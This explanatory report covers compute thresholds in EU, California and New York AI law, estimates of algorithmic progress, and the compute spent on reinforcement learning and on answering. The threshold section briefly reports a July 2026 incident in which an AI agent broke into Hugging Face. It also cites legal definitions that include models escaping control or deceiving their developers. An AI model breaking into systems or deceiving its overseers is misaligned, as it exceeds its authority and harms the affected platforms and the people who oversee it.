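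EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", which makes it a model with systemic risk. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or reasonably expecting to, as AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date* explains. The developer then has other duties, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum fine at 3% of global turnover or €15 million. In October 2026 the Commission was reviewing more than 30 companies' answers to requests for information about their safety measures, according to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The requests do not mean that the companies broke the law.

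Under Article 51, reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission must amend the threshold when changes in technology, such as better algorithms, require it. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision and a way for companies to rebut the presumption. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, but the Commission had not committed to a change. In September, Ansari (2026) still listed the threshold as 10^25 in *Beyond Training*.

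California's law has two levels, set out in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, is a "frontier developer". A frontier developer must publish basic information about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting its affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Every three months it must normally send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. An earlier version of the bill set the revenue threshold at $100 million and included independent audits from 2030.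 Legislators changed both provisions to meet objections, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

New York uses the same compute and revenue figures but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state and renew it at least every two years. Fines run up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Governor Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025 but found its obligations too broad and unspecific. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the amendments she signed on 27 March 2026, which brought the act closer to California's law.

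Executive Order 14110 created the 10^26 figure that both states later used. President Biden's administration was worried that AI could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and with cyberattacks. No federal training threshold has replaced the order's, though Congress is considering several competing bills.

Export controls limit who can buy the chips needed for a large training run. The US Commerce Department introduced them in October 2022 to slow China's military modernisation. In January 2025 it added the "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", which gave trusted allies easy access to advanced chips and set quotas for many other countries. The framework also covered the export of trained models. Within four months, under a new administration, the department announced it would rescind the framework. In December 2025 the government allowed sales of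 Nvidia's H200-class chips to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue.

The government can also apply export controls to particular models. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that such restrictions halted access to two Anthropic models on 12 June 2026. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

### Do compute thresholds pick out dangerous models?

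A training-compute threshold is a sensible safety rule if more compute means more capability, more capability means more risk, and someone can measure the compute, but critics dispute all three assumptions.

Scaling laws support the link between compute and capability for models trained by the same method. The link is much weaker across methods and companies, as GPT-5, Grok 4 and the Claude models show. Developers can also deliberately stay under a compute limit. Ansari cites Pistillo and Villalobos, who list four ways to do so: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, expanding an existing model, and using more compute when the model answers. Ansari suggests that this last method could reduce the training compute needed for a given capability from 10^26 to 10^24 operations, but gives these figures as an illustration, not a measurement.

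Regulators can change a compute threshold, but they first have to decide what it is for. Better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, so a threshold meant to catch every model that could help build a biological weapon has to fall over time. A threshold meant to catch only the few most advanced models has to rise as long as the largest training runs keep growing. At fivefold growth a year, the largest runs go from the EU's threshold to California's in about 17 months. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold, and since June 2026 Anthropic has wanted the threshold for large American developers to be 10^25 instead of 10^26. Both requests can be reasonable, because they start from different numbers and serve different aims.

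Gupta and Reddie mainly dispute the link between capability and risk. They point out that the Ukrainian military uses models with only millions of parameters, on hardware about 14 times less powerful than an H200. A Chinese-origin data set called Zhousidun is designed to train models to spot radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Such a system would fall far below any training-compute threshold. Conversely, a very large model may have no connection to weapons.

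These examples count more against export controls than against the laws in California and New York. If the aim is to slow a rival's military modernisation, small military models matter a great deal. The state laws have a narrower focus on catastrophic risk, which they define as the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must result from a model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks unsupervised, or escaping control. These dangers depend more on general ability, which large training runs have tended to provide. But California's legislators acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation.

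Gupta and Reddie also argue that a threshold can drift from its purpose if officials never define the harm it should prevent. When the Commerce Department withdrew the diffusion framework, it cited burdens on industry and damage to diplomatic relations but did not discuss which misuse the rule would have stopped.

A developer with good records can easily count its training compute, but this is hard for everyone else. Anthropic's disclosure showed that outsiders could be wrong about a leading company for most of a year, and developers usually keep the figures secret for competitive reasons. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model may not know how much compute went into the original. But a regulator that can demand records from developers and cloud providers doesn't have to rely on public estimates. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update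 the law's definitions. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify it.

### A threshold as a first filter

Many defenders of thresholds accept these objections in part. They see a threshold as an easy-to-apply first filter that selects models for closer examination, and Ansari agrees that it is useful for this but insufficient alone. False alarms are tolerable because the developer of a harmless model above the threshold only has to do some testing and paperwork. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because the law then doesn't require anyone to examine it.

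This defence applies better to the EU's threshold than to California's or New York's. In the EU, a model that passes the threshold is then evaluated, and the Commission can designate a model below it using the broader criteria in Annex XIII. In California, a model below 10^26 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. The state encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving such models. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall into this category.

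McCandlish argues that this gap has already mattered, because relying on the 10^26 threshold alone left a July 2026 incident outside regulation. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that in that incident an agent powered by two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers. A lower threshold might not have been enough, however, because California's definition of a critical safety incident requires death, injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely.

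Anthropic proposes combining a lower compute threshold with a test of company size. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a federal regime that would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its AI research budget exceeds $1 billion a year. Anthropic has an interest in how Congress writes these rules, and its draft would override some state laws. But McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, because more of Anthropic's models would be regulated. Small companies would stay exempt, even if one found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

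## Better methods: reaching the same capability with less compute

Developers regularly find ways to train an equally capable model with less compute, by changing the network's design, the training procedure or the data. Researchers call these savings algorithmic progress. The faster this progress, the sooner developers can stay under a fixed legal compute threshold while training a model that would once have exceeded it. According to Epoch AI, the error bars on published estimates run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The range is wide partly because data are limited and partly because researchers use the same term for different measurements.

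### A curve shifted sideways

On a chart with training compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis and capability on the vertical axis, models of different sizes trained by the same method lie along a rising curve. A better method shifts the curve to the left, so a developer can reach any given level of capability with less compute, or train a more capable model with the same compute.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, describe the size of the shift with a function f. If the old method reaches some level of performance with C operations, the new one reaches it with C/f(C). When f(C) is 3, a model that used to take 3 × 10^25 operations takes 10^25. If the shift is the same at every budget, f is a constant and the two curves are parallel. Researchers then often multiply the gains since a reference date into a single number and define

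effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute

With compute growing fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute would grow 15-fold.

"Algorithmic" is a slightly misleading word here, because better training data also shifts the curve. The measure also misses some engineering work. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of keeping chips busy, which gets harder as chips become faster and training runs use more of them. A company that works hard to hold its utilisation steady appears from outside to have made no algorithmic progress.

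### Progress at the frontier and catching up

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) measures how fast the compute needed to reach a capability falls once someone has reached it. This catch-up progress is fairly easy to observe by comparing the smallest training run that has reached a given test score with the smallest one a year later.

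Progress at the frontier is the contribution of better methods to the best models. To measure it, researchers estimate how much compute the old methods would have needed to match today's best model. Nobody has trained a model with the old methods and that much compute, so researchers extrapolate from smaller training runs.

Followers have some advantages over leaders. They know that the capability is possible, and they can train on text that the leader's model has written. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97% of the capabilities of a larger model, BERT, and took 3% of the compute, but BERT had to be trained first. Catch-up estimates are therefore much more useful for predicting how soon a smaller group could train a model with a known dangerous ability than for predicting when a new ability will appear.

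### What the estimates measure

The most widely used estimate comes from Anson Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Ho's team found that efficiency doubled every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is 2.83-fold a year, or about 22,000-fold in all. The estimate covers only pretraining. It also assumes that efficiency depends only on the date, as if every developer had equally good methods at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that if that assumption is wrong, the true rate could be as much as nine times slower. Epoch AI calls this objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

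*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a later study by Ho and colleagues, uses a score combined from many benchmarks in place of prediction error. It relates a model's capability to its training compute by

capability = k × log C + b

where k is the number of points that ten times more compute adds, and b is the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k from families of models trained in similar ways, and then worked out b for every other model. Dividing the yearly rise in b by k gives the gain in orders of magnitude of compute. Their result was about sixfold a year, with a range from no gain to 50-fold.

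The range is wide because the answer depends heavily on k. Suppose b rises by 8 points a year. If k is 10 points, efficiency grows 6.3-fold a year, but if k is 16 points, it grows 3.2-fold. According to *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, the estimate of k rests on 12 models from three generations of Meta's Llama.

MIRI's own analysis avoids using k by tracking the least training compute used to reach each capability level from 2023 to 2025. The median reduction across levels is 16-fold a year, and an average weighted towards the levels with better data is about 60-fold. Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba are consistent with such rates. Qwen3-30B-A3B came seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and outperformed it with about a tenth of the training compute, which corresponds to a 40-fold reduction a year. However, the newer model reasons before it answers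 and produces so many more tokens that it costs more to run, which offsets some of the saving in training.

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result by making later models look efficient in comparison. MIRI's analyst repeated the calculation without them and got a median of 16-fold and a weighted average of 44-fold, and Shah withdrew this objection. His other doubts remain. The rates for single capability levels range from about 2-fold to 30,000-fold, which suggests that the method is very noisy, and newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks. Still, the two made similar predictions for the near future. Starting from a DeepSeek model that took 3.8 × 10^24 operations, MIRI's analyst predicted that the compute needed for a similar score would fall 20-fold within a year,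 and Shah predicted 13-fold.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They split each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, into contributions from training compute, the release period, the developer and the individual model. Ten times more compute typically lifted a score of 50% to about 69%. Between the first and last release periods, improvements in methods shared across the field had the same effect as multiplying compute by 7.5. The midpoints of these periods are about 20 months apart, so this is roughly 3.5-fold a year.

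Mertens and colleagues attribute about 80–90% of the performance of the best model in each period to compute, but across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the differences in performance. Efficiency varies widely between developers. It also varies between models from the same developer, with a 41-fold gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Methods matter most for small models. The compute that a major developer needed to score 15% (after correcting for guessing) fell 50-fold in about two years.

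| Estimate | Data | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023 | Average efficiency of pretraining | 2.8× |
| Mertens and colleagues | 809 models, 2022–2025 | Methods shared across the field | About 3.5× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark scores | Quality of methods, given an estimate of k | About 6× |
| MIRI | Cheapest models at each level, 2023–2025 | Catch-up, including later training stages | 16× to 60× |

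Most of the differences between these estimates come from what they measure. The lowest estimate leaves out everything after pretraining. The 3.5-fold figure leaves out methods that companies keep secret. The highest estimate includes distillation and follows the most efficient model at each level instead of the average one. Epoch AI's best guess for all of training is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Threefold a year is therefore a reasonable figure for ordinary pretraining in the past, but it is probably too low for how fast followers catch up now.

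### A few innovations that pay off at scale

Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions that could explain a 22,000-fold improvement in efficiency over eleven years. They removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. They tested normalisation, optimisers, learning-rate schedules and several other components, and most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate results gives a predicted 21.7-fold advantage over an LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, but the measured advantage was 7.9-fold. Including published estimates for innovations they had not tested still left the total below 100-fold.

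Much of the missing progress appeared when the comparison was repeated at different sizes. Transformers with and without the improvements made since 2017 gave nearly parallel curves, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with compute, from 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance to 29 times at a better one. The switch from the 2020 scaling advice to Chinchilla's more even split between model size and data also helps more in larger runs.

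Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated these gains to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for a notable model in 2023.

| Innovation | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers (scaled by the 2020 advice) | 352× |
| From the 2020 advice to the Chinchilla split | 3.7× |
| All other innovations | 2.6× |
| Total | About 3,360× |

The first two account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10^16 operations, by contrast, the whole decade of progress may have improved compute efficiency only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement expected from Moore's law. By this estimate, a university laboratory with a small budget saw far less algorithmic progress than a company training at the frontier.

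The main reason for caution is that the experiments are small. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the figure of 352 comes from extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large transformers and hardly any time on large LSTMs, so better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. Ho and colleagues' estimate is 6.5 times the total found here. The difference could reflect better data, which Gundlach and colleagues did not test.

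Epoch AI suspects that better training data explains much of the gain in efficiency. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improved tenfold a year, the later model would be about a million times as efficient. Their designs look too similar to explain a gain that large. Changes in training text could explain it, since developers now filter the text heavily and write some of it for the tasks they care about.

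### Why efficiency and compute do not simply multiply

A scale-dependent innovation breaks the definition of effective compute, because the gain is no longer one number. Suppose that the part of the loss above the floor falls as K × C^(−k) with the old method and as K' × C^(−k') with the new one. The new method matches the old when

K' × (C/f)^(−k') = K × C^(−k)

and solving for the gain gives

f(C) = (K/K')^(1/k') × C^(1 − k/k')

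If the two exponents are equal, the power of C is zero and the gain is constant. In a hypothetical case where k is 0.065 and k' is 0.10, the gain grows as C^0.35, so a hundred times more compute makes it five times larger.

This makes algorithmic progress appear even in years with no new methods. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the gain in the example rises by 64% a year although the method stays the same. Gundlach and colleagues report almost the same number for a real case, a series of ever larger transformers with a "mixture of experts", a design in which only part of the network works on each token. The efficiency of these models grows by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it is always about twice that of ordinary transformers, so the growth rate relative to those is zero. A rate of algorithmic progress therefore means little unless the reference method is stated.

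Multiplying a measured efficiency gain by the growth in compute also counts some of the compute twice, because part of the efficiency gain exists only while compute is growing. If a forecaster assumes fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency, a freeze on compute would therefore reduce the threefold as well. Whitfill and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument, since in their model companies need growing compute to discover better methods. Gundlach and colleagues add that an innovation that helps only in large runs can look useless in a small experiment, so a developer short of compute may never notice it.

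The amount of double counting depends on how often someone measures. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of the extra compute, it would have to train a model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 operations. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that smaller model, the gain from methods alone is 2.5-fold. The correction is modest because compute only tripled between the two measurements, and it would be much larger over a decade in which compute grew a millionfold. Davidson wants AI companies to publish both numbers, which would settle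 much of this argument.

### Anthropic's claim about recent progress

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, December 2026) argues that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. The main evidence is that most of Anthropic's 2026 models came from small training runs. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) gives an older example from the same post. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. The differences in score came from reinforcement learning.

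This need not contradict the finding that compute explains 80–90% of frontier performance, because the two claims cover different things. Mertens and colleagues' data end in March 2025, shortly after the release of GPT-4.5, the best model in their data and an unusually large one. They also calculate compute as 6ND, which leaves out reinforcement learning, and they judge capability by exam questions.

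They also relied on estimates for closed models, which may be too high. They put the growth in compute at the frontier at nearly 5,000-fold. Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which takes about 8 × 10^23 operations. If the 5,000-fold growth starts there, GPT-4.5 would have taken about 4 × 10^27 operations, eight times as many as the largest run known to Epoch AI. A lower estimate would reduce the share attributed to compute, but not drastically, because the shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale. Growth from Llama 2 70B to that largest known run would be about 600-fold, or 2.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for 5,000-fold.

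Kaplan's account is more convincing for 2026. If Anthropic's training runs stayed small, larger runs cannot explain its string of record-setting models, and scale-dependent innovations cannot explain much of the gain. Epoch AI had already noticed that capabilities were improving without much growth in training compute, and thought better data was the more likely cause. But Kaplan's claim covers only the compute used in each model's training run. Anthropic also uses compute for the experiments that lead to better methods, and Kaplan has not shown that the methods would have come as quickly with less of it.

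### How a fixed threshold erodes

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 operations today. If the compute it needs falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

10^26 / g^t

operations. The table also gives the number of chips for a 90-day run, assuming chips rated at 10^15 operations per second and 40% utilisation. Today's run would need about 32,000 of them.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed after two years | Chips for a 90-day run | Time until 10^25 is enough |
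|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3,600 | 25 months |
| 6× | 2.8 × 10^24 | 890 | 15 months |
| 16× | 3.9 × 10^23 | 130 | 10 months |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, only well-funded companies will be able to afford that capability for some time. If it falls sixteenfold a year, a start-up or a university could afford the capability within two years. The higher rates are the relevant ones here, because a threshold of this kind concerns developers who are catching up to a capability that already exists.

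A regulator could lower the threshold as the compute needed for a capability falls, but the threshold would soon cover a great many harmless models. The 3.9 × 10^23 operations in the last row is less than half of what Meta used to train Llama 2 70B in 2023. A regulator can use compute to identify the first models to reach a capability, but it becomes nearly useless for finding later ones.

These rates may not hold for the capabilities that worry regulators. They come from benchmark scores, which developers of small models have a strong incentive to optimise, and a small model that matches a large one on a test may still lack its breadth. Methods that work best at large scale also lose some of their advantage as the compute budget shrinks. However, the 50-fold fall that Mertens and colleagues found suggests that distillation and better data have worked well for small models.

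### Who catches up, and how fast

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025), Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue that diminishing returns to compute will eventually bring developers with small budgets close to the leaders, even if the leaders' compute keeps growing much faster. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, a developer with ten times Chinchilla's compute gets a loss 0.05 lower than a developer with Chinchilla's compute. If the weaker developer had a thousand times Chinchilla's compute and the leader had a thousand times as much as that, the leader's compute advantage would grow from tenfold to a thousandfold, but the difference in loss would shrink to 0.03.

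The argument assumes that all developers train models to predict the same kind of text, and so approach the same floor on loss. It also assumes that a small difference in loss means a small difference in capability. Both assumptions look weaker than they did in 2025. Reinforcement learning rewards models for completing tasks, which has no obvious floor, and OpenAI's models became far more capable after GPT-4 with little change in loss. If the best innovations help mainly at large scale, leading developers also benefit more from each of them.

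ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies trail American ones by six to seven months. At a catch-up rate of 16-fold a year, a follower six and a half months behind needs about 4.5 times less compute than the leader did, but at threefold a year it needs only 1.8 times less.

Several Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, release models with open weights, so anyone can download the parameters. The lag of open-weight models is not quite the same as China's lag, because Chinese companies can keep their best models closed and developers elsewhere also publish weights. The open-weight lag may matter more than the cost of training for the spread of a dangerous capability. Someone who downloads a capable model needs only enough compute to run or fine-tune it, and a threshold on training compute does not affect them.

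The lag also depends on how openly the leaders release their work. ChinaTalk thinks Chinese companies would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American ones so closely. They train on the output of American models, copy proven efficiency gains, and buy similar training environments more cheaply. If American companies held each new model back for six months, their followers would have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from it. Part of the measured catch-up rate therefore comes from the leaders' openness, and that rate could fall if they became more secretive.

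## Compute spent on reinforcement learning and on answering

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can make it more capable without repeating its pretraining. They can train it further with reinforcement learning (RL), which accounted for the differences between Anthropic's three Sonnet models. They can also spend more compute on each question by letting the model reason for longer or try several times. A developer pays for RL once, but extra compute for answering raises the cost of every question.

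### How reinforcement learning works

Developers usually start by fine-tuning the pretrained model on worked solutions, so that it writes out its reasoning before it answers. In RL, the model then makes several attempts at the same problem, say 16. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. The training software adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right attempts more probable and those in the wrong attempts less probable. The process then repeats with the updated model and other problems.

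If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026) argues that developers pay for so many examples from human experts because the model needs some chance of finding the solution before RL can help.

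RL also provides little information for the compute it uses. A model can learn something from every token in pretraining. But in RL it may write thousands or even millions of tokens before it gets any feedback, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* points out.

### RL curves level off

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a formula that predicts the result of a long RL run from its early part. They settled on an S-shaped curve for the share of problems solved, R, after an amount of RL compute C:

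R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, and A is the ceiling that the model would approach with unlimited RL compute. M is the compute at which the model has made half of the gain from R₀ to A, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. If R₀ is 30%, A is 61% and B is 2, the model solves 45.5% of problems at M, 54.8% at twice that compute, 59.2% at four times and 60.5% at eight times. The three doublings add 9.3, 4.4 and 1.3 percentage points.

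Most of the experiments trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems, with 1,000 held back for testing. The experiments took over 400,000 GPU-hours in total (a GPU-hour is one chip running for an hour). In the largest run, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, and it closely predicted the results of the next 50,000. For comparison, the Chinese company DeepSeek had used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL, on older chips, for its model R1-Zero, equal to 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3.

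The ceiling depends on the method. In one comparison, higher numerical precision in the model's last layer raised it from 52% to 61%, with an error margin of 2 points. Larger batches and longer reasoning slowed progress at first but led to a higher ceiling, so a developer who compares methods only in short runs may choose the wrong one. Model size also matters, since a much larger model needed only a sixth of the small model's RL compute to overtake it.

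Khatri and colleagues left open how pretraining affects these curves. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this in chess, where pretraining and RL take little enough compute to repeat many times. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then used RL on chess puzzles. Models with lower pretraining loss did better after RL, and this correlation grew stronger with more RL compute. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL. The best share of compute for RL rose as total compute grew, from 5% to 32% in the smallest model they tested this way. They found a similar link between pretraining and RL in mathematics, but tested only one model size there, a language model with 1 billion parameters. On this evidence, pretraining and RL complement each other, and RL compute brings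 little improvement when pretraining was weak.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the S-shaped curve with a simpler straight line, in which each tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points. Both fitted early training almost perfectly. When the researchers continued training to nearly twice the compute, a model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but much less so for coding and planning. The straight line must eventually fail because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems, but a short training run does not show when that will happen.

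### Longer reasoning

When a model reasons before it answers, each step it writes becomes part of the input for the next. This lets it split a calculation into parts, detect a mistake and try another approach. Each token takes about 2N operations for a model with N parameters, fewer than in training because the parameters are not updated. Ten times as much reasoning therefore takes at least ten times as much compute.

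Accuracy often rises by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in this compute. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025) derive this pattern in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* from a model of reasoning as a search through connected skills. In *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) shows OpenAI's original 2024 charts for o1, in which accuracy on a mathematics competition rises with both RL compute and compute spent on answering.

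*How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) compares using compute for RL training with using it to generate longer answers. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL training as o1, which improved results about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens. On two benchmarks, o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5. If ten times as much RL training has the same effect as three times as much reasoning, matching the effect of 100 times as much reasoning would take about 10,000 times as much RL training. This estimate is based on a few models from one company, and the models also differed in other ways. RL training can still be the better use of compute for a popular model, because it saves tokens on every later question.

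### Repeated attempts

A model can also attempt a problem several times from the beginning. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 2% and k = 100, all the attempts fail with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%.

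This formula applies to a single problem. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) explain in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* that using a benchmark's average success rate gives too high a figure, because problems differ in difficulty. The table compares two invented benchmarks on which a model solves 2% of problems at the first attempt.

| Attempts | Every problem has p = 2% | Half have p = 4%, half are impossible for the model |
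|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 35 | 51% | 38% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 228 | 99% | 50% |

Real benchmarks also contain problems of unequal difficulty. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had a DeepSeek model fix faults in real software. It solved 15.9% of the tasks with one attempt and 56% with 250. If each attempt had had a 15.9% chance of success on every task, 250 attempts would have solved nearly all of them. The 56% was still higher than the 43% solved by the best single-attempt system of the time.

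Repeated attempts help only if the user can tell which answers are correct. A program can do this by running tests on code or checking each step of a formal proof. Without such a check, a user with 100 attempts at p = 2% has about two right answers mixed in with 98 wrong ones. Taking the most common answer does not help if the model makes one particular mistake more often than it gets the right answer. A check that accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones would still leave the user with about two right answers and five wrong ones.

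The gains from RL and from repeated attempts partly overlap. Shen and colleagues found that RL clearly improved a model's first attempt at a chess puzzle but did little to raise its chance of success within 16 attempts, except in the smallest model. On easy puzzles, RL mostly reinforced good moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes led the model to good moves it had almost never chosen, but it also reinforced bad ones. In mathematics, Cheng and colleagues often found that RL improved the first attempt but lowered the chance of success within 1,024 attempts. On a planning task that the original model rarely solved, RL raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. RL can therefore widen or narrow the set of problems a model can solve, and the first-attempt score does not show which has happened.

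### What to train when many people will use it

Over a model's life, its developer spends about

6ND + 2NT

operations on pretraining and serving, where T is the number of tokens that the model reads or writes in use. Serving overtakes pretraining when 2NT is greater than 6ND, or when T passes 3D. For Chinchilla, with 1.4 trillion training tokens, that would be 4.2 trillion tokens. A model that writes 10,000 tokens per question instead of 500 gets there with one-twentieth as many questions.

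A smaller model uses less compute for each token it serves, so a developer who expects heavy use can save compute overall by training a smaller model on more data than the Chinchilla split recommends. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) uses the 2022 Chinchilla formula to calculate the saving. A developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens could train a 7-billion-parameter model for longer and use 17% less compute in total. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens served, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which saves 28%.

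Sardana and colleagues also trained 47 models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The loss kept falling, but more slowly than formulas fitted to ordinary training runs predicted, so the real savings may be smaller. The developer must also estimate demand before training starts, and the extra training is wasted if few people use the model.

Small models are more attractive when a model can attempt each question repeatedly, because a model with a tenth of the parameters can make ten times as many attempts with the same compute. Roberts and colleagues optimised model size, training data and the number of attempts together. According to their formulas, the best choice was a much smaller model trained for much longer, and they confirmed the advantage by training such models. However, all of these models had fewer than a billion parameters. The researchers also counted a question as solved if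 any attempt was right, so their advice is weaker for work that is hard to check.

RL is a third use of compute. It takes between 2 and 6 operations per parameter for each token, because the model must write every attempt but the developer may not train on all of them. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, the chip engineer Reiner Pope assumed that developers spend about the same amount of compute on pretraining, RL and serving. Pope guessed that a leading model serves 50 million tokens a second for two months, about 200 trillion in all, and concluded that it would train on about as many. If the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, the Chinchilla rule would recommend only 2 trillion training tokens, a hundredth as many. Every input is a guess, but even a tenfold error would leave the model far above the Chinchilla recommendation. Training on 200 trillion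 tokens would also use half the text that Villalobos and colleagues thought was available.

### The budget at which people become better value

Results improve with spending, so a comparison between a model and a person has to specify a budget. In July 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, proposed the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and a person would achieve the same improvement on a task. The agent is better value below that budget and the person above it. The measure assumes that agents find the easy improvements quickly and then slow down, while people keep making progress.

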